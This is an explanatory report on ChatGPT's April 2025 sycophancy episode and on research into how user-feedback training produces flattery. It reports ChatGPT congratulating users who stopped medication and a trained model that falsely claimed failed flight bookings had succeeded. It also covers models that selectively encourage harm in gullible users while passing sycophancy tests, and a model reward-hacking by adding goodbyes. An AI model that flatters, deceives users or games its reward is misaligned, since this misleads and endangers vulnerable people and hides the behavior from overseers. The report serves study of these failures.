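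The Reddit user Trevor050 shared a screenshot. On Sunday, April 27, an X user reposted it, called the April version the "most misaligned model released to date" and asked when OpenAI would shut it down. Engadget then included the X post in its report on the rollback.

Another Reddit user, DepthHour1669, wrote about a friend who had been asking ChatGPT for relationship help. The user wrote that ChatGPT used to be good at this, but now it agreed with every negative thought the friend had and said the couple should break up. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and code, reposted the complaint on X with a warning about manipulation. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quoted it on Monday, April 28.

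Goldman's outline and the friend's relationship were ordinary use, but other users set out to provoke the model. The X account @AISafetyMemes posted a prompt in the voice of someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because, they said, the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the writer's strength and courage and said it was proud of them. VentureBeat called this an "example prompt", and its later article, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, described the user as "pretending" to have paranoid delusions. Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English. ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults" his mind.

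A few examples are hard to interpret. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that a Reddit user told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, and it answered, "I am so proud of you". He may have meant it, or he may have been trying much the same test as @AISafetyMemes. An X user, @IndieQuickTake, posted screenshots of a long exchange that ended in what the user called an open endorsement of terrorism. A user can strongly steer a chatbot over a long exchange, so a reader would need to see every message to judge how much of the ending was due to the model rather than the user's prompting.

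A staged prompt is still a fair test, because ChatGPT could not distinguish an invented person hearing radio signals from a real one, who could have received the same reply. But a person who stages a test can try ten prompts and post the worst answer, and people who pass the story on may forget that it was staged. The Transformer newsletter's *The dangers of sycophancy* reported that the model had egged on users who appeared to be having psychotic episodes. Those users may have included testers as well as people who were ill.

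The Reddit user with the "shit on a stick" business shared the prompt along with the reply, so other people could repeat it. The two medication posts are a rough repetition, since ChatGPT congratulated the writer both times in different words. VentureBeat reproduced one reply to each prompt and did not report how many times anyone had tried it.

Users described the problem with the words "yes-man" and "glazing". Altman also used "glazing" before he settled on "sycophant-y", and by Monday McLaughlin was writing "glazing/sycophancy" as if the two were the same thing. A shared name made the posts easier to find and report. It also grouped a gushing first sentence with encouragement to stop taking medication, although the second is much more serious.

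The complaint reached Altman quickly because he was reading X. He agreed with one user on Friday, April 25, before the reposted screenshot and three days before the @AISafetyMemes prompt, so neither can have persuaded him that there was a problem. They may have hastened the rollback, but the timing alone doesn't show that. Georgetown Law notes that McLaughlin also replied on X and that Jang answered questions on Reddit.

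Some users wanted more than a repair. On OpenAI's own forum, in a thread titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user quoted the company's first explanation and rejected it. The user asked when people would be able to understand how the model differed from day to day, complained that there was no accountability and wrote, "A twitter post is not sufficient." The user thought OpenAI should have been restructuring how it evaluates models. This was a contest in the full sense because the user still wanted reasons and a change in procedure after OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

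Simon Willison also found the first explanation "relatively thin", though he thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. He had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. When OpenAI published the longer account on May 2, he said he was delighted and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

### Annoyance, dishonesty and danger

People objected to the April version for at least three reasons, often in the same post. The mildest was that it was tiresome. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* quotes a user who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT told them they had just said something "deep as hell". A reply like this can be tiresome without being dangerous or even false.

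The second objection was that the praise was dishonest and therefore worthless. Goldman's worry about second-rate ideas was one example, and another was a complaint on Reddit, reported by SiliconANGLE, that so much agreement made ChatGPT almost useless. The X user @signulll posted that a "non technical" sister found it hard to trust ChatGPT because it validated everything. According to the same post, the update was also ignoring custom instructions, the standing requests that users can save in their settings. If so, some people who had asked for less flattery could not get it.

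The third was that flattery could hurt someone. Willison told Goldman that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. The developer Sean Goedecke thought it was dangerous for ChatGPT to tell people who used it for advice or therapy that they were always in the right. He also wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of the flattery in OpenAI's models for months. He had earlier advised users to present their work as someone else's, both to get a more honest opinion and to see how much of the praise had been for the person asking.

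OpenAI accepted these objections in roughly the same order. On Sunday, April 27, Altman called the personality "annoying". In its first explanation, on Tuesday, the company wrote that sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and "cause distress". By Friday, May 2, it had raised safety concerns that included mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. OpenAI had therefore acknowledged the possibility of such harms within a week of the release, before lawsuits made them a much larger issue.

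What a company has to do depends on which complaint it accepts. If the complaint is that flattery is annoying, the company can let users choose among personalities, as OpenAI promised on April 29. That would not make the praise true, and it might not protect a person in distress, who could well choose the warmest personality. To address those problems, the company would have to test models for flattery and be ready to hold back a version that failed, even if users liked it.

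Many critics also had a theory about OpenAI's motive. The forum user thought the company was using praise to make people stay longer, trust the product and eventually pay. Goedecke's "dark pattern" is a designer's term for an interface that manipulates its users. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for about 72 hours in November 2023 while Altman was out, agreed about the danger but not the motive. He wrote that flattery was the inevitable result of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, not of OpenAI "being Bad and making a Mistake", and that Microsoft's Copilot showed the same thing.

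Four days before OpenAI published its explanation, Shear came close to part of it, since a favorable A/B test did help launch the April version. But "inevitable" is too strong, because OpenAI could have stopped the launch when its testers raised doubts.

### The Model Spec and shared judgment

At least one critic, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, did cite the written rule. He told Goldman the day before the rollback that the Model Spec had "an entire section" on avoiding sycophancy. He was concerned that the company had trained and released a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted. Goldman published Adler's remarks on May 1, after OpenAI had restored the older version, so they could not have added to the public pressure for the rollback.

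Shear, Delangue, @signulll and the two Reddit users did not mention the Spec in the posts that VentureBeat and Engadget reproduced, and neither did the forum user, who was writing on OpenAI's own site. They each posted an example and expected readers to see what was wrong with it.

Users didn't need a rule to see what was wrong with the worst examples, such as a chatbot congratulating a delusional person for giving up medication. The Spec was more useful for Adler's point that OpenAI had failed by its own standard and did not fully control what its training produced. Adler thought this would be hard to fix. He warned that training a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid obvious flattery.

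### User-led auditing

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) had already described this kind of public investigation in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. They define everyday algorithm auditing as the ways people detect, understand and question a system's harmful behavior while using it in daily life. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely. Most of the cases concern bias, such as unequal treatment by race or gender, so flattery fits less well, but their definition covers any problematic behavior.

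In their best-known case, from September 2020, a Twitter user posted a wide picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview cropped the colleague out. He flipped the picture, and the preview still showed only him. Other users joined in. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it. After the users' tests, the company promised to rely less on the software and give people more control over cropping.

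Shen and colleagues divide such an audit into four phases: initiation, in which someone runs into the behavior, usually by accident; raising awareness; forming and testing hypotheses; and remediation. The April complaint went through all four in less than a week, but the hypothesis phase was weak. The Twitter users had changed one thing at a time and argued over the results. In April, many people posted striking ChatGPT replies, but the documented examples include no such experiment.

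The closest users came to an audit was when an X user known as Pliny the Liberator compared the old and new system prompts, but OpenAI later denied that the phrase he pointed to was the cause of the sycophancy. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a stricter definition of an audit, which requires the auditor to query a system repeatedly and draw conclusions from its responses. By that standard, a single screenshot is closer to a tip than an audit.

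How much a tip can prove depends on the claim. Shen and colleagues distinguish instance-based audits, in which one case is enough to justify a remedy, from comparison-based audits, which need many cases and statistical analysis. When Google Photos labeled a programmer's Black friends "gorillas", nobody had to show how often it did so, because it should never have happened. The researcher Latanya Sweeney saw ads about arrest records next to her own name, but she had to search for many names to find out whether Google showed such ads more often for names that sounded Black.

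The complaint about the medication prompt is instance-based. If the screenshot is genuine and complete, it proves that the model could give that reply, and the objection that such replies are dangerous needs little more evidence. The claim that ChatGPT flattered everyone is comparison-based, and screenshots are poor evidence for it because people don't post the dull answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even if only one in 100,000 of them had received an outrageous reply, 5,000 people would have had one to post.

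Users might have made a stronger complaint by pooling ChatGPT's answers to Whiton's question. By ChatGPT's own figures, only about one person in 50 has an IQ above 130. If a few hundred users had asked the question and most had been told 130 or more, most of those estimates would almost certainly have been wrong. Users could have shown this without taking an IQ test. To blame the April update in particular, they would also have needed answers to the same question from the March version.

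Even a careful count of flattering replies couldn't have explained why the model flattered people. The forum user blamed greed, Pliny blamed the system prompt, and Shear blamed A/B tests, but each could have cited the same screenshots. Only OpenAI could compare versions of the model trained with and without each change.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee attention either. Shen and colleagues describe hotel guests who found that Booking.com would not let an overall rating fall below 2.5 out of 10, even when they chose the lowest score for everything. They were right, but hardly anyone noticed, although the company eventually changed the system. Small businesses that accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews to sell advertising never proved it, but their complaint led to nearly 700 lawsuits and a great deal of publicity. The April complaint was loud and largely correct, but the confirmation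 came from OpenAI, which withdrew the model and explained part of the cause. Two weeks later, Futurism reported little evidence of a fix.

### How Reddit users flagged sycophancy later in 2025

Users kept pointing out ChatGPT's flattery after April 2025. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (January 2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana examined r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members that OpenAI does not run. Because many people don't know the word "sycophancy", the researchers searched for 73 related terms from the academic literature. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written by 54,014 users from July to December 2025. They then read a selection closely, grouped what they found into themes, and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

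Users detected flattery in several ways. Some looked for stock praise such as "Perfect" at the start of an answer. Others relied on what they already knew. One gave ChatGPT weak startup ideas and found that it approved them all. Users also put the same question to rival chatbots, or asked it twice with a different slant to see whether the answer changed. The Model Spec's rule on facts makes this last method, a consistency check, possible, but none of the users quoted in the study mentions the Spec when describing it.

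People who noticed the flattery wrote custom instructions, skipped over the compliments, switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with one. About 8 percent of the discussion concerned instructions for reducing flattery. These remedies don't change the default for other users, and someone who gets better answers by writing a good instruction no longer complains to OpenAI.

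Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.46 percent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 9.96 percent positive. Some of the people who liked it were dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, and said that validation had helped them. The researchers call the figures estimates, not true prevalence, and the two are too close, and the method too rough, to say which side was larger. For example, word lists are bad at sarcasm, and one could have counted @signulll's April post, "i love that ppl asked for less of a yes man", as praise. The sample also leaves out anyone who never posted about the subject, and it begins two months after the rollback, so it can't show what users thought in April.

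In the discussion the researchers studied, one user blamed ChatGPT's flattery on the old system prompt and quoted the line about matching the user's vibe, months after Willison had published his correction. Another remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic. That user may have meant the restored version, but if not, they had reversed the order of events. Only about 0.05 percent of the discussion blamed training on human feedback, or roughly 70 posts and comments if the percentage is of all of them. Many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable deliberately, for business reasons, though the researchers gave no figure for that theory.

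One user took some of the blame, telling others that they were getting irritating, sycophantic answers because "I prefer significant affirmation" (the researchers' paraphrase). The user was guessing about how ChatGPT learns, but a reward signal built from clicks can have a similar effect.

### Who was heard

The April complaints that reached the most people came mostly from heavy users with an audience. VentureBeat's headline mentioned a former chief executive and "power users". Trevor050's screenshot reached Engadget through someone else's X account, and DepthHour1669's post reached a wider public through Delangue. The woman who no longer trusted ChatGPT was not technical, but her complaint appeared in the press because her sibling ran a popular account on AI and politics.

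These critics did not speak for everyone. The users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the version that the critics wanted withdrawn, and Transformer found it concerning that "lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy". *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) opened with "Nobody likes a suck-up", but OpenAI had launched the model partly because its measurements suggested the opposite. Other users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI had measured users' approval through clicks and return visits that the public could not see, while the critics' objections were public and came with names and examples.

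Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called the backlash "reasonable yet huge". It was huge partly because of who was posting. Whether it was reasonable depends on the objection. If users objected only that ChatGPT had become annoying, a few thousand vocal users had no better claim than the people who enjoyed its manner, and OpenAI would have had good reason to follow the majority. The objections that its replies were dishonest or dangerous don't depend on how many people share them, because one user with a screenshot can correctly identify a dangerous reply that a whole test group missed.

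The people most affected may also be the least likely to complain. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) points out that users tend to prefer sycophantic systems and can fail to notice the flattery, because it confirms what they already believe. In the experiment, people asked a chatbot for advice on personal conflicts, and some saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic. The more explicit warnings lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not make them less susceptible to its influence. Someone who is told they are right during a quarrel has little reason to screenshot the reply and complain. DepthHour1669 made the complaint about a conversation in which a friend had the most at stake.

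## Theory and training experiments: how user ratings can produce flattery

Training can produce flattery without anyone intending it, although several of ChatGPT's critics in April 2025 thought OpenAI had made it flatter people on purpose. A short calculation shows how unintended flattery can arise, and experiments, including some on Meta's live products, show where real training is more complicated.

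### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model on two reward signals. The primary reward, P, scores an answer for accuracy, helpfulness and agreement with the developer's written guidelines. The user-rating reward, U, is higher for answers that people are likely to give a thumbs-up. A weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the ratings count, and the total reward is

R = (1 − w)P + wU

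A user now asks what the model thinks of a weak business idea. The numbers in this example are invented. A candid answer, which explains why the business would probably lose money, has P = 0.8 and U = 0.4. A flattering answer has P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. The candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The totals are equal at w = 0.375, and above that weight the flattering answer has the higher total.

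The model doesn't suddenly switch from one answer to the other at that point, because training only changes how likely each answer is. A standard idealization multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/0.1), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The 0.1 sets how strongly training responds to differences in reward, and a smaller number would mean a stronger response. If the two answers start out equally likely, the results are:

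| Weight on ratings (w) | Candid answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Flattering answer's share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 20% |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 73% |

As w rises from 0.2 to 0.5, flattery grows from one reply in five to almost three in four. The average U rises from 0.50 to 0.77, so the change would look like a success in an A/B test that recorded only ratings. The average P falls from 0.74 to 0.58, but the developer would have to measure that separately.

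Two changes can also cause harm together even if neither does alone. At w = 0.3, the candid answer still leads by 0.06. Suppose an unrelated change makes the primary reward slightly more lenient, raising the flattering answer's P from 0.5 to 0.6. With no weight on ratings, the candid answer still leads by 0.2, but with both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.01. The combined effect OpenAI described is therefore at least arithmetically possible. But a developer who counted flattering replies would have had a warning, since the change in w alone raises their share from 5 percent to 35 percent.

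The example assumes that users rate the flattering answer higher. If they gave the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.4, more weight on ratings would make the model more candid.

### When training increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general condition under which RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. The paper considers prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, sorts the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it, and measures sycophancy as the share that agree. This measure leaves out a lot of flattery, such as lavish praise for a poem, but it includes agreeing with a user who wrongly believes that a business idea is good.

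They assume that training pushes a model toward high-reward answers while penalizing it for moving too far from where it started. The exact solution to that problem is the rule used in the invented example: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(βr) and rescale. Here r is the reward and β the strength of the optimization, which was 10 in the example. From this rule they derive the change that training makes to the share of agreeing answers:

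change = p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The starting shares of agreeing and correcting answers are p₁ and p₀. The average of exp(βr) is m₁ among the agreeing answers, m₀ among the correcting ones and Z among all answers. If the model starts with some answers of each kind, training increases sycophancy exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. In the invented example at w = 0.5, the formula gives the flattering answer a rise of 23 percentage points, from 50 percent to the 73 percent in the table.

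If the starting model almost always corrects the user, the product p₁p₀ is close to zero, so training increases flattery only slightly. If one reply in 100 had been flattering at the start, the same training would have raised that to fewer than three in 100.

m₁ and m₀ give high-scoring answers more weight than an ordinary average does, and the extra weight grows with β. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average, so training with a small β increases agreement. At β = 1, the few high-scoring corrections already outweigh all the other answers, and training reduces agreement. The reverse can also happen: if a few flattering answers score high enough, training with a large β can increase agreement even though corrections have the higher average. A developer who knows only that candid answers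 get better ratings on average therefore can't be sure whether training with a large β will increase or reduce agreement.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward to the raters' judgments. In the most common method, the Bradley-Terry model, trainers collect raters' choices between pairs of answers and fit scores so that the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can make the reward favor agreement or correction. If the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer in those pairs are positive, the reward favors agreement on average, and weak optimization increases sycophancy.

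Raters who mildly prefer agreement overall can still train a candid model if they reject the worst flattery firmly enough. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1 percent of the time in the remaining tenth, where the flattery is appalling. They prefer agreement in 54 percent of their choices, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative, so the reward would favor correction.

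These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and perfect optimization. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates all three. When the reward model fits the comparisons badly, the results are guaranteed only if the raters' bias exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the error. The formula for the change holds for any reward, but the explanation of where the bias comes from applies less directly to thumbs data, where each click rates one answer in one conversation, than to the side-by-side choices that the Wall Street Journal's sources described.

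Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. An independent rater may not hold that belief. They did not test this conjecture, but it is relevant to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which come from people judging replies to their own messages, often about their own plans.

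The researchers tested how often rewards favor agreement. In some prompts, they added a mistaken guess to a factual question. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the figure was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

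Training would reward an error on many of these prompts, but on most the reward favored the correction. Shapira and colleagues point out that some of the gap may also come from style. They produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, and the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging.

The researchers next split the prompts by whether the reward model favored agreement or correction. They then used a simpler form of optimization, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. Choosing from more answers made the chosen ones more sycophantic where the reward model favored agreement, and less so where it favored correction. This supports the central prediction that optimization amplifies whichever tendency the reward favors. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

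Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. If m₁ is greater than m₀, the penalty is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)

and otherwise it is zero. They prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. In the invented example at w = 0.5, λ is 0.1. The flattering answer loses exactly its lead, and its share goes back to 50 percent.

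The example also shows a weakness in the correction, which stops training from increasing flattery but does not reduce flattery that was already there. A model that flatters half the people with bad business ideas is still a poor adviser. The correction also requires software that can recognize both explicit and implicit agreement, and trainers who know which beliefs are false. A model may learn to exploit the software's mistakes, much as Steven Adler feared that training against flattery would remove only the obvious kind. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

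### From simulated users to live traffic

Researchers had tried training on thumbs feedback before the April update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (late 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, to please simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then started the next round with the updated model.

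The experiments used four settings. In the first, users resembling therapy clients wanted support for harmful urges, such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage those urges. In the second, users asked about politics, and the model came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. The third gave the model a flight-booking tool that always failed. The simulated users could not see the error and disliked hearing about one, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the fourth, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, and the model learned to play down the risks.

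Most of this was rare or absent in the starting model. Training has little to amplify in such a model, but repeated rounds can still make a rare behavior common. In the invented example at w = 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7. If every round starts from the model that the last one produced, flattery can grow from one reply in 100 to 60 in 100 after five rounds.

Williams and colleagues also varied how many users rewarded bad behavior. In the therapy setting, they made only 2 percent of users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and those users' ratings rewarded bad behavior. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while advising everyone else properly. This would barely change an average over all users, and standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect it. The trained model scored about the same on those tests as the original. Even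 if OpenAI had run a standard sycophancy test in April 2025, the test might have missed some of the worst behavior.

Even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training material, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

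The researchers wrote the simulated users in these experiments to reward bad behavior, so the results show how training responds to such users, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues call the setting with undecided users unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly give this sort of feedback and that this would be enough for training to produce the bad behavior.

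Meta later tested a similar method on real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users gave a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then added its score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety.

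This is the closest published counterpart to the invented example. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the predicted heart. The match isn't exact because they applied each reward to its own set of prompts and did not reduce the older weights when they added the new one. At the highest setting, the heart still had 23 percent of the total weight. They then gave each version to a different group of users, with at least a million prompts per version.

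| Weight on the predicted heart | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts as the weight rose, while the score from the helpfulness reward model fell. The smaller rise in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from below 1 percent to almost 19 percent. That interval is also calculated as if every prompt were independent, though one person may have written many of them. The larger rise is much harder to explain by chance.

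The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also contained more goodbyes, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The extra goodbyes, which neither Meta nor users had explicitly asked for, are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a quirk of the measure.

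Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it would do little to discourage a comforting falsehood. It also tended to score justified refusals low. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where flattery can do more damage than in a request for a recipe. However, the researchers did not measure sycophancy, so their test can't show that hearts made the model agree with false beliefs.

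They suggest a different design for later work, in which the heart counts only if an answer is helpful enough. In the invented example, requiring a P of at least 0.7 would exclude the flattering answer at any value of w. A weighted sum has no such minimum, so a high enough rating can always make up for a poor answer.

### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Another Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the product widely in July 2024 and kept updating the model until April 2025, the month of OpenAI's rollback. The team openly trained for engagement, which it measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they interacted each time.

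Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch improved engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception, V12, raised regular use by only 0.05 percent and reduced the amount of use by 2.9 percent. The reward models' scores had warning signs. A model trained on the public's conversations rated V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. Another, trained on internal conversations, rated them higher only 43.7 percent of the time.

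Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted, meaning that it had learned to score well on one reward model in ways that did not carry over to people. They now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. In the invented example, U stands for what users would really click. In practice, a developer trains on a prediction of U, and heavy training can produce answers that the prediction overrates and that may please neither the company nor its users.

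The team also studied models that predicted thumbs-up clicks and other user reactions, and found several biases:

- **Flattery at the end of a conversation.** People often gave a thumbs-up as they were leaving, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to favor pleasantries.
- **Delayed feedback.** People tended not to rate a clarifying question but did rate the final answer, so the predictor favored long answers over questions. An adviser who asks how much of your savings will go into the business would lose out to one who starts writing the business plan.
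- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could do well by recognizing the type of conversation while learning little about which reply was better.
- **Earlier messages.** The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little to the latest reply.

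All of these biases can arise even when users don't want to hear flattering lies. For example, someone who clicks thumbs-up to politely end a useful chat is rating the whole chat, but the training data record the click as a rating of the last message.

Because of these biases and V12's failure, the team used thumbs predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. V12 is weaker evidence against thumbs data than that decision may suggest. Nie and colleagues blame its failure on overfitting to a reward model and don't say that they trained it directly on thumbs. They also judged it a failure because engagement fell. Their listed response metrics include emoji, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy, and they count a 33 percent rise in positive sentiment as an improvement.

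User ratings still affect training when they are used to rank answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward models pick one, and if its score is high enough, the Meta team adds it to the examples for the next round of supervised fine-tuning. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the best of several answers can amplify sycophancy under much the same condition as reinforcement learning. If flattering and candid answers are equally likely and the flattering ones score higher, the highest-scoring of four answers will be flattering 15 times out of 16. The Meta team's method is safer mainly because the thumbs prediction is only one of several scores and the model can't keep adjusting its answers to exploit that prediction during reinforcement learning.

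### What this makes plausible about GPT-4o

OpenAI's explanation of the April sycophancy describes a process that can happen. Meta's heart experiment shows that giving even a modest weight to users' reactions can change a model's manner on a live service. The biases that the other Meta team found in thumbs ratings give some reasons why those ratings would favor pleasant replies.

The research also suggests how memory, one of the changes OpenAI named, might have contributed. Williams and colleagues' model flattered users selectively, based on hints about their character, and they warned that a chatbot's memory could supply such hints. Fresher data, another named change, could have raised p₁ if it contained more flattering examples, making the model more sycophantic before any reward was applied. OpenAI has reported neither effect. The theory is too general to identify the cause, because it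 fits all three changes as well as others that OpenAI didn't name.

The experiments can't identify it either, because none of them used GPT-4o, its users' clicks or OpenAI's reward weights. Nie and colleagues write that end-of-conversation flattery reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, but they cite OpenAI's account of that problem, so their remark adds no independent evidence about GPT-4o.

Training on different signals also produces different behavior. Responses from both of Meta's heart-trained versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's and tended to end conversations. The Times reported that HH, the withdrawn GPT-4o version, did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI may have rewarded something that hearts don't capture, or its users may have clicked for different reasons. Meta's live test also produced nothing like the congratulations ChatGPT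 gave to people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Williams and colleagues did produce behavior that bad, but by training on feedback from simulated users designed to reward it.

OpenAI could narrow down the cause without retraining GPT-4o if it kept its old reward models. It could write agreeing and correcting answers to a few hundred prompts that contain false beliefs, much as Shapira and colleagues did, and score them with the reward mix from before the April update and the one used for it. If the newer mix scored the agreeing answer higher on many more prompts, the reward would be the likely cause. Scoring the answers again without the thumbs signal would show how much of the shift came from users' clicks. If the two mixes gave similar results, the data or the starting model would be a more likely cause.

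## Preference data and user studies: do people favor flattering answers?

Training on ratings makes a model flatter people only if the ratings favor flattery. If they do, OpenAI could tell its critics that users had asked for the April version through their ratings. Researchers have tested whether people favor flattery by examining records of people's choices between answers, and by having people use a flattering chatbot and then judge it.

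### Where the claim comes from

The main support for the claim comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The companies had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback.

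They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature mattered when the others stayed the same:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

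Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices left out of its training data, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data did.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views and was otherwise equal to its rival would win at most about 56 percent of the time. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is wrong.

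Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake. They scored the replies with the preference model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95 percent of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

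This was a severe test because the researchers selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts and did not let the crowdworkers check facts online. The crowdworkers also did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so when they chose a false answer, it had misled them rather than flattered them.

Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy and found that optimizing against the preference model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. The researchers concluded that human preferences were one cause among several.

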